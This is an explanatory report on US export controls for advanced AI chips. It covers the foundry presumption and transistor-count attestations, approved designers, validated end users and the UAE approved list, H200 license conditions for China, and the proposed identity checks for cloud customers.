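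In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful transaction, according to Taiwan News, so a $1 billion fine would suggest at least $500 million in unlawful sales. It would also be more than three times the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei. At the time it was unclear how or when the matter would end (Cao 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). No settlement seems to have been announced since.

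### Why the earlier red flag was not enough

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave chip factories their own red flag. A chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, probably needed a license. In the January 2025 rule, BIS explained that this had not worked because some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance limits, and because a customer could order a die just below that number and have another company package it into something more powerful.

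A factory also could not easily check what a customer told it about performance. Its contract might forbid it to analyze the design file, and performance can be hard to judge even with the file. BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished chip, which are harder to misrepresent. The factory knows which process it used because it runs the process, and it can find out the transistor count by packaging the chip itself or asking the company that does.

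### The presumption

The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it. It applies to those made with a process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. A factory or packaging company that wants to export, reexport or transfer such a chip must presume that it belongs to the upper tier of AI chips and that its designer meant it for data centers. The second part of the presumption removes the exemption for most consumer hardware, so a phone processor starts out with the same status as one of Nvidia's data center chips. Only factories and packaging companies have to make this presumption, so it doesn't bind a dealer who resells the chip.

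A factory or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized" and supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the upper-tier limits.
2. The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
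3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text has no higher figure for 2028, apparently by oversight. Outside these three routes, a factory may not rely on what the customer says about the chip, whereas the general guidance lets a seller do so until a red flag appears.

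BIS's first list of packaging companies had 24 names, including TSMC, which the Commerce Department was investigating at the time. The listing still makes some sense, because a company can count transistors accurately even when it is deceived about who will get the chips.

### One chip through the test

Suppose that in 2025 a company in Shenzhen designs a chip for security cameras and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The factory's process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, and the die measures 300 square millimeters. The rule estimates the transistor count by multiplying the two:

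90 million × 300 = 27 billion

The chip's transistor count is below 30 billion, so the factory can attest to the count and overcome the presumption if it packages the chip in Taiwan. If an unlisted company in China packages it instead, the factory has no acceptable attestation and needs a license.

If the customer wants two of these dies in one package, the rule adds their transistor counts, which gives 54 billion, and the presumption stands. Under the 2023 red flag, a factory that made only the dies would have had no warning, because each die has only 27 billion transistors.

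With a single die of 350 square millimeters, the formula gives 31.5 billion transistors, which is slightly over the limit. But the formula assumes that the designer has packed the whole die as tightly as the process allows, so it can greatly overstate the true number. In close cases the factory may use design software to count the transistors in the layout file, and the chip passes if that count comes to, for example, 25 billion.

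A chip can have few transistors and still be powerful enough to need a license. If the original 300-square-millimeter die performs 240 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is 240 × 8 = 1,920 and its performance density is 1,920 ÷ 300 = 6.4. Both figures exceed the upper-tier limits of 1,600 and 5.92. The attestation removes the presumption, but a chip above these limits still needs a license. If the designer lied about the chip's performance, the factory could have all its paperwork in order and still send a controlled chip to Shenzhen.

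BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. Even if one is, the loss is limited, because a buyer would need many of these smaller chips to match an Nvidia H100. National Law Review gives the H100's TPP as 15,832, about eight times that of the hypothetical chip.

### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is one that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33 names, most of them large companies such as Apple, Boeing, Nvidia and Sony. Other companies can apply to a committee of US agencies. Applicants must describe their ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips they expect to design, and agree to let US officials inspect their premises. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country cannot apply. BIS can suspend or revoke an approval.

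Authorized status is a temporary alternative for chip designers that BIS has not yet vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, with no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also give the factory information about itself, which the factory passes on to BIS.

For each authorized designer, the factory completes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some concern signs of a sham company, such as a missing website, an invalid address or a phone number from another country. Others cover the designer's owners, overlaps between its senior staff and those of blacklisted companies, and payments from countries with no part in the deal. A "yes" that the factory cannot explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead. Every quarter, the factory sends BIS the form and the names and quantities of the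 controlled or presumed-controlled chips it sold to the designer.

The form would not have applied to Sophgo, which could not have become an authorized designer because it is Chinese. For Chinese customers like Sophgo, the January 2025 rule relied on transistor counts instead. The form is better suited to catching a front company in Taiwan or Europe that poses as a chip designer.

BIS planned to restrict authorized status starting April 13, 2026. Shortly before that date, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) postponed the change to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. After December 31, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

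### Narrower routes from November 2026

The January 2025 rule still let Chinese designers lawfully have modern chips made abroad if the chips had few enough transistors. The November 2026 rule, which deals mainly with remote access, largely removed that option. A factory can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption if the designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in China, another country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Instead, the designer generally has to be approved or authorized, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

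The 27 billion figure therefore no longer helps the camera chip from Shenzhen. Its designer cannot be approved or authorized either, so the factory needs a license even if the chip's performance is far below the limits. A Malaysian designer can at least apply for approval. Designers elsewhere can still use transistor counts, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes.

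The November rule also requires a license for any shipment, to any country, of an upper-tier chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight identifies Israel as particularly affected because its designers cannot be authorized. An Israeli company that designs advanced chips therefore faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. Israeli designers had been ineligible since January 2025, but this mattered less while BIS was not enforcing its worldwide license requirement for AI chips.

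### How the factory rule compares with a bank's duties

The factory rule resembles banking law much more than the general red-flag guidance does. When a factory relies on a designer's authorized status, it must look into the designer's identity and ownership even if nothing seems wrong. It must also keep the completed form and report to BIS on a fixed schedule.

A bank reports only the transactions it finds suspicious, and it is not allowed to tell the customer. A factory, however, reports all its sales of the relevant chips to authorized designers, who know about the reports because they agreed to supply the information. BIS gets a regular record of who is ordering what, but a factory with doubts about a customer has no confidential way to report them except the tip line open to any exporter.

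Liability is also closer to the banking model. A factory that ships a presumed chip to China without a license can break the rules even if the chip turns out to be harmless. BIS does not have to show that a diversion took place or that the factory knew of one, just as bank regulators do not have to trace a crime to a bank's weak controls. But the rule does not subject factories to scheduled examinations or require them to track the chips after delivery.

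BIS could prescribe checks for chip factories partly because few companies are involved. It observed that only a small number of factories can make these chips, so their reports can cover a much larger number of designers. A refusal is also more effective because a designer turned away by TSMC has few other places to go outside China, whereas a customer turned away by a server dealer can try dozens of others. Inside China, the designer could try SMIC, though Huawei's reported use of TSMC dies suggests that SMIC was not a full substitute.

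The factory can also check the chip itself by measuring the die and counting its transistors, whereas a dealer cannot tell by looking at a server whether it is going to Johor or Shenzhen. But the die does not show who the final user will be, so BIS added the form and, in November 2026, rules based on the designer's location and ownership.

### The cost to small designers

BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more license applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, which it estimated would take a total of 385 hours, or less than 14 minutes each. For the April 2026 postponement, it expected 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which designers use to apply for approval, each taking about half an hour. These time estimates look far too low for work that can include tracing a company's ultimate owners or listing the technical details of every planned chip.

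Large companies can absorb the extra hours, and those on the first list did not have to apply. A start-up has to apply, and one factor the committee considers is whether an applicant has a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, which a new company cannot have. If the committee takes longer than 180 days to decide, the start-up loses its authorized status while it waits. Its factory may then need a license to ship chips that it could previously ship without one.

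A small designer in a partner country can avoid most of this if its chips have fewer than 30 billion transistors, because its factory can attest to the count. The rule mainly burdens start-ups that design large chips, including those trying to compete with Nvidia in AI. Nvidia has been an approved designer since the rule took effect.

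## Pre-approved data centers and licenses with screening conditions

BIS can also vet chip recipients itself. A validated end user is a foreign recipient that BIS has approved in advance, so shipments to it need no individual license. Until 2024 most approved recipients were semiconductor companies in China, including the local subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix. On October 2, 2024, BIS opened the program to data centers. An operator that let the US government closely examine its business, customers and buildings could then buy chips from any seller. BIS has since abolished the data center program, but it approves recipients by name in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and attaches screening conditions to licenses for sales to China.

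### The bargain of October 2024

The terms are in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The program covered countries where advanced AI chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5. An approved operator could receive the chips, and most other controlled goods that a data center needs, without a license for each shipment. To apply, it had to tell BIS about:

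- its ownership and structure, and any dealings with governments or armed forces
- any business with companies on the Entity List or on BIS's list of military end users
- its current and potential customers, unless a law or an exceptional circumstance prevented this
- the controlled items it wanted, the reasons it needed them and the computing power that each use required
- the physical security of each site, and the rules on which employees could enter or log in
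- its cybersecurity, including how it logged activity, handled incidents and managed the identities of cloud tenants
- its network design and service providers
- its plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain
- its export control training and compliance program

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State jointly judged the applications. They also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology, so an operator could qualify only if that government had also talked to the U.S. government.

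BIS granted approval by letter and set conditions according to the risk. Its examples of conditions include barring people who work for countries or companies of concern, limiting the computing power such customers could use, and letting US officials inspect the site. The operator could use the chips only at its own approved locations. Twice a year, it had to send BIS an inventory of the chips, a record of when they arrived and who received them, an account of how it was using the computing power, and a list of customers that described what each was doing.

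The seller had much less to do. Before the first shipment, it had to get the operator to certify that it would follow the program's rules, and it had to notify the operator in writing of what it was shipping. If a fraudster ordered servers in an approved operator's name, this notice could expose the fraud, provided the seller sent it to the real operator. Companies that reexported chips to the data center also reported the quantities to BIS every six months, which BIS could compare with the operator's inventory. If a distributor in Singapore reported sending 5,000 chips to a site in Abu Dhabi and the operator's inventory showed 4,600, BIS could ask about the other 400.

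The rules for pre-approved data centers came closer to a bank's duties than any of the rules for dealers or chip factories do. The operator had to know its customers, keep track of what they did, run a compliance program and accept examination, and it could lose its approval if it failed to do so. Unlike a bank, it did not have to file confidential reports on suspicious customers, and it could avoid all these duties by not applying for approval.

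### Universal and national authorizations

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration made the program part of the AI Diffusion Rule, its worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips. The rule made an exception for 18 close partners, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Elsewhere, a recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 Nvidia H100s) without a license. For many countries, sellers could expect BIS to approve larger orders until the country reached a cap. A company planning large data centers outside the partner countries therefore had good reason to seek approval in advance.

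BIS now offered two kinds of approval. Companies from the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. National status was open to companies from any country without a US arms embargo, but it covered only specified locations and a set amount of computing power. Companies from outside the partner group also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States.

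BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* limited where a company with universal status could put its chips. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and it could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

Suppose an American operator owns 100,000 identical chips. At least 50,000 must be in the United States. The operator could put another 25,000 in Japan and Germany, which are partners, and the last 25,000 elsewhere. Since no country outside the partner group can have more than 7,000, the operator needs at least four such countries to place them all:

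7,000 + 7,000 + 7,000 + 4,000 = 25,000

If the operator wanted 10,000 chips in Brazil, it would have to own about 143,000 in total (10,000 ÷ 0.07).

The limits apply to computing power, so an operator could not get around them by sending fewer but stronger chips. If 20,000 of the 100,000 chips were a newer model with four times the TPP of the rest, the total computing power would equal that of 160,000 older chips (80,000 + 4 × 20,000), and 7 percent of that is 11,200. The operator could send Brazil 11,200 older chips or 2,800 newer ones.

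The January version was also far more specific about security. Data centers had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock patrols by guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude former employees of the Chinese government or military. They had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and report thefts and losses within 30 days.

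### How the program ended

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days from January 15, 2025, to comply with most of its provisions and a year to meet the main security requirements (BIS, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that in May, just before the first deadline, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The 75 percent and 7 percent limits therefore never took practical effect.

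It is unclear whether any data center ever joined the program. The list of approved users in the October 2024 rule contains only companies from the older program, and BIS expected the expansion to bring only about ten applications a year. After May 2025 most operators, such as those in Malaysia, had little reason to apply and show BIS their customer lists. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS continued to enforce the license requirement for its most powerful tier of chips only for certain countries of concern and under the headquarters test.

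The program could still have helped operators in the Gulf, where sales did need licenses, but the Commerce Department dealt with the largest buyers there individually. *US approves semiconductor sales to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Aliyeva, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the department authorized exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart.

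Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the data center authorization. The same rule's license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries gave many operators there a reason to want advance approval just as BIS stopped offering it.

### The approved list in the United Arab Emirates

Since July 10, 2026, sellers have been able to send advanced AI chips to the UAE without a license if the final recipient and every end user are on BIS's list in *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*. The list covers the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also names the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. The approval of G42 and Core42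 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply again.

The Commerce Secretary decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which had a say in the data center program, have no formal role.

The published terms are less extensive than those of 2024 and do not require an approved company to hand over customer lists, submit inventories or accept inspections. BIS may have obtained such promises privately, since the approvals follow a May 2025 AI agreement between the two governments. BIS also points out that it has an export control officer in the country and works with the local authorities. But outsiders cannot tell what G42 must do to stay on the list.

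A seller has to confirm that the recipient and all the end users are on the list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) warns that checking the purchaser is not enough. Suppose a trading firm in Dubai orders 500 servers for Core42. The seller does not have to assess whether Core42 is a suitable recipient, because BIS has already approved it. But the seller still has to find out whether Core42 really wants the servers, since an impostor can exploit an approved name that sellers no longer question. The seller also has to find out whether Core42 will pass any of the servers to an organization that is not on the list, such as a state-owned oil company.

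The EAR's other restrictions on end users and end uses still apply to companies on the list. One of these is the November 2026 limit on computing power for Chinese-headquartered customers, so it should also apply to approved companies in the UAE.

### The conditions on H200-class chips for China

For China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the license requirement and added screening conditions to the application. Its January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To get that review, the seller must meet the rule's conditions, several of which concern the buyer's own customers.

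The seller must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures. These procedures must prevent military and intelligence users, weapons programs and blacklisted parties from using the chips remotely. The seller must also list any intended remote users located, or with a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the buyer is a cloud provider, it may not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the seller has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give barred parties remote access to those models.

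BIS in effect asks the seller to vouch for the buyer's screening, much as an American bank must check a foreign bank's controls before opening an account for it. But the American bank can watch the payments afterward, while a chip seller sees little of what happens inside a Chinese data center. The rule does not require the buyer to send regular reports or accept inspections, although BIS says it will routinely check the certifications and can add conditions to an individual license. The buyer also has weak reasons to be strict, because a Chinese cloud company that turned away its own country's armed forces would take a considerable risk at home to satisfy a foreign regulator.

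An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller declared. The testing guards against sellers that understate their chips' performance, but it does not establish who will use the chips.

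Under the testing rule, chips made in Taiwan must also pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at about the same time. President Trump's plan for the H200 included a 25 percent fee paid to the government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), but the January rule contains no fee.

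Other conditions protect American buyers. The seller must show that exports to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert factory capacity from those customers. For each chip model, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau together can receive at most 500,000.

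The easier review applies only to end users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site abroad, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt, where American officials could presumably check on the chips more easily.

### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps its licensing decisions confidential, but on November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its legal powers to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved just over 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of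 nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

Those four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, Outlook India reports. The department replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which adds significant security requirements. The listing dates also complicate the criticism. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew them, and relisted them only in June, after BIS had approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese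 tech giants* (2026). Being on the list also does not automatically make a company a military end user under the EAR.

The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese buyers. In its announcement, the committee does not identify them or say that BIS approved their use. Nvidia responded that the licenses carried "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it has stopped shipping H200s to China. If the committee is right about the intermediaries, the license requirement at least brought them to BIS's attention before any chips shipped.

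Probably far fewer chips have been delivered than approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licenses. Deliveries seem to have grown after that. Business Today reports that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October.

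Stricter screening would not end the dispute over these sales. Kessler argued in BIS (2026) that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. FDD, a Washington think tank, objects that even limited sales help both China's AI sector and its military by making up for the lower quality of Chinese chips, which implies that sales to honest civilian buyers also do harm.

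### Approving the recipient or checking each sale

The three arrangements ask for very different things in their published terms:

| | Data center program (2024–2026) | UAE list (2026) | H200-class licenses (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | The operator | The recipient | Each application |
| Customers disclosed to BIS | All, current and potential | None specified | Remote users tied to China and seven other places |
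| Regular reports from the recipient | Every six months | None specified | None specified |
| Consent to inspection | Required | None specified | None specified |
| Limit on quantity | Shares by country, from January 2025 (never enforced) | None specified | Half of US sales of the same chip |

Under advance approval, BIS questions the operator, which has the tenants' contracts. BIS can then compare the answers with what other government departments know, which no dealer can do. A rejected operator cannot get around the decision by trying another dealer, though under the 2024 rule it could still apply for individual licenses. An approved operator that misbehaves risks losing all its future shipments rather than a single order.

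But an approval can go out of date if the operator gets new owners or replaces a respectable tenant with a worse one. The 2024 rule required operators to report such changes promptly, but an operator with something to hide might not do so. When each sale needs a license, BIS can look at the buyer again and reduce the quantity. For example, it approved less than a tenth of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba wanted. If BIS misjudges one application, the mistake affects only the chips in that application, whereas a mistake about an approved operator affects every shipment until somebody notices.

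Supporters of ending the data center program can argue that it was voluntary, so the operators most likely to divert chips would never have applied. It was also demanding, and an honest company could fail to qualify because its government would not give assurances. The percentage limits might have done harm if BIS had enforced them, because a country that was not on the partner list, such as India, would have had a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

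These are good arguments against the percentage limits and against relying on the program alone, but weaker ones for abolishing it. The program offered US officials a regular count of the chips in a foreign data center and the operator's consent to inspections. BIS also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year and a half before it had a replacement, which National Law Review compares to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. The replacement applies to operators that would never have volunteered, but BIS could have kept a simpler version of the authorization beside it. A well-run data center in Johor with no American parent could then have qualified once, instead of needing a license each time it buys chips.

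## The proposed identity checks for cloud customers

A company can train an AI model on chips rented from a cloud provider, and for years BIS did not require the provider to ask who was renting them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify all their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. The proposal would have given cloud providers most of the customer-screening duties that banks have, but no final rule seems to have followed.

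### Why renting a chip was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned in an advisory opinion that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The service was therefore not subject to the EAR, and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still count as an export.

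BIS still requires Americans to get a license for any service, including cloud services, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But a provider that asks its customers nothing will rarely know that its services will assist such work.

The opinion also dealt with a license exception for computers that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria were not allowed to use, even remotely. BIS decided the ban did not apply when a cloud spread its work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a given user was on. That reasoning does not fit AI training well, because a customer training a large model typically reserves a particular block of servers for weeks or months.

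In 2014 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about online stores whose customers run a program on the store's servers instead of downloading it. The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that this involves no export of software. DeButts (2014) counts it as BIS's third opinion on cloud services. The opinion decided only the question about software, though lawyers often cite it together with the 2009 opinion as settling the status of rented computing power.

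Neither opinion attracted much attention outside the software industry until BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia H100 could still lawfully rent one in Virginia or Malaysia. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms that export controls did not bar data centers from offering such access until the November 2026 rule.

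### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal began with a concern about foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for theft or espionage and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It would also have covered free trials.

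The proposed rule would have required each provider to have a written customer identification program and, before opening an account, to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. If everyone was American, the rule would not have applied to the account. Otherwise, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and phone numbers, verify the identities through documents or other means, and log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

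An American provider was also responsible for its foreign resellers. It could deal only with resellers that ran a similar program, and it had to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The reporting duty covered foreign customers training large AI models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce planned to define these models later by technical criteria, such as the amount of computing used in training. A provider that knew of such a training run, or of a deal that could lead to one, had 15 days to report it. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in the EAR. The report had to identify the customer and state:

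- the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates
- the training practices, including the model of chip
- how the customer protected the finished model's weights, and any security incidents affecting its model weights or source code in the past four years

The duty could apply to investors too. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model of this kind.

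The Commerce Secretary could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts. An order could apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to others who did so. It could also apply to customers in a whole country if a significant number of people there did either. Orders would expire after a year unless the Secretary extended them, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply.

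The proposal would give cloud providers several of the duties that banks have. They would have to identify customers and their owners, run a compliance program and undergo government assessments, and they could be liable for a weak program even if no crime resulted. Providers would also have to certify their programs every year, and Commerce could ask for an audit. The main bank duty that the proposal left out was a general duty to report suspicious customers, though Commerce asked for comments on whether to add one. The requirements would be mandatory, unlike the data center authorization that BIS opened later that year, which was voluntary.

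The proposed rule would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting AI chips. A company in Beijing that gave its real name and owners could have opened an account and trained a model, and the provider would only have had to report the training. The power to cut off accounts applied only to malicious cyber activity, not to training a model. The rule also didn't cover foreign cloud providers unless they resold an American provider's service, so a data center in Johor with its own Nvidia servers could have kept renting them to anyone. The rule would have helped chip controls by providing information about who was renting what.

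### Two executive orders, one since revoked

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal under its program for the security of information and communications technology, which was separate from the EAR. The bureau had taken over that program in 2022. The authority for the proposal came from two executive orders based mainly on the president's emergency economic powers. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump issued on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, called for the identity checks and the power to restrict accounts. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training.

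When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which removed the stated basis for the reseller and training provisions. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could in principle still adopt the identity checks alone. It does not appear to have done so by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology rules, shows no step after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, also lists the rule as not enacted.

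### Cost, privacy and foreign competitors

Commerce never issued a final rule, so it never formally answered the comments on its 2024 proposal. It had, however, answered an earlier round of comments from 2021, which raised some of the same objections.

Commerce estimated that the checks would cost a total of between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. Its low figure assumes that 20 providers would each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 nationwide, which is too few for a market that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, put the cost much higher, at $2.5 billion a year. It applied the share of revenue that American banks spent on know-your-customer compliance in 2019, about 5.2 percent, to the cloud infrastructure industry's revenue of $48.6 billion.

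That estimate is probably too high, since the proposal did not require providers to watch ordinary customers' activity as banks watch payments. Commerce expected each new account to take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39. At that price the industry would have to check about 64 million foreign accounts a year to spend $2.5 billion:

$2,500,000,000 ÷ $39 ≈ 64 million

Providers would also face fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms. The i2Coalition, a group of mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure companies, called the cost analysis flawed and said there was no evidence that the rule would work. Commerce had considered excluding small providers but rejected the idea because it expected attackers to use them instead. It offered to let American resellers adopt the identification program of the provider whose service they sold.

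SIIA argued that the Stored Communications Act bars cloud companies from giving the government customer records without legal process, and that an executive order cannot override a statute. This objection is serious for the training reports, which would go to Commerce automatically, but weaker for the identity checks, because providers would mostly keep those records until investigators asked for them. SIIA also warned that the reports could endanger an agreement with the European Union on transfers of personal data. In reply to similar privacy concerns in 2021, Commerce said that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers.

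SIIA expected both honest and malicious foreign customers to move to foreign clouds, the honest ones to avoid revealing confidential plans. Commerce promised to consider the harm to American competitiveness before cutting off accounts, but that promise did not address the effect of the identity checks themselves. The danger of customers leaving may be smaller for AI training than for ordinary web hosting, because foreign clouds also need advanced chips and the United States can impose conditions on them through chip sales, as it did in November 2026.

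Others doubted that the checks would catch anyone. According to SIIA, a presidential advisory committee found in 2023 that it was at best unclear whether the checks would help, partly because sophisticated attackers rarely open accounts in their own names. SIIA preferred to require anti-abuse programs, which look for suspicious behavior. Commerce had already offered these programs as a way to earn an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports. Industry views varied, though, and Commerce reported that the 2021 commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers.

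### The research case for cloud screening

Researchers had proposed screening cloud customers more because of AI than because of hacking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that screening would close a gap in export controls and give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI. It would also allow more precise control than restrictions on chip sales. A government can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut off access at any time, but it can do little about a chip that has already reached China.

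The researchers' scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as technology changed. Commerce's proposed identity checks covered a foreign student on a free trial as well as a company training a large model, so much of the industry's criticism about cost and breadth does not apply to the researchers' scheme. False names are also less of a problem, because a hacker may need one cheap server for a weekend, while an AI developer needs thousands of expensive chips for months. A front company could still rent them, but the provider would have good reason and enough revenue to investigate such a large customer properly.

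Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described four roles that providers could play: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They argued that providers can use information they largely already have to tell how much computing a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. SIIA appeared to disagree, telling Commerce that a provider normally sees only the amount of computing capacity and the type of infrastructure.

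The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the amount of capacity reveals a good deal. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A customer that rents 25,000 of them for 116 days, or about 10 million seconds, and gets 40 percent of their peak speed performs:

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for large models. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its billing records, and can estimate the 40 percent utilization. It can also identify customers who could not have reached the threshold. A customer renting 1,000 chips for the same period could not exceed 10^25 operations even at full speed.

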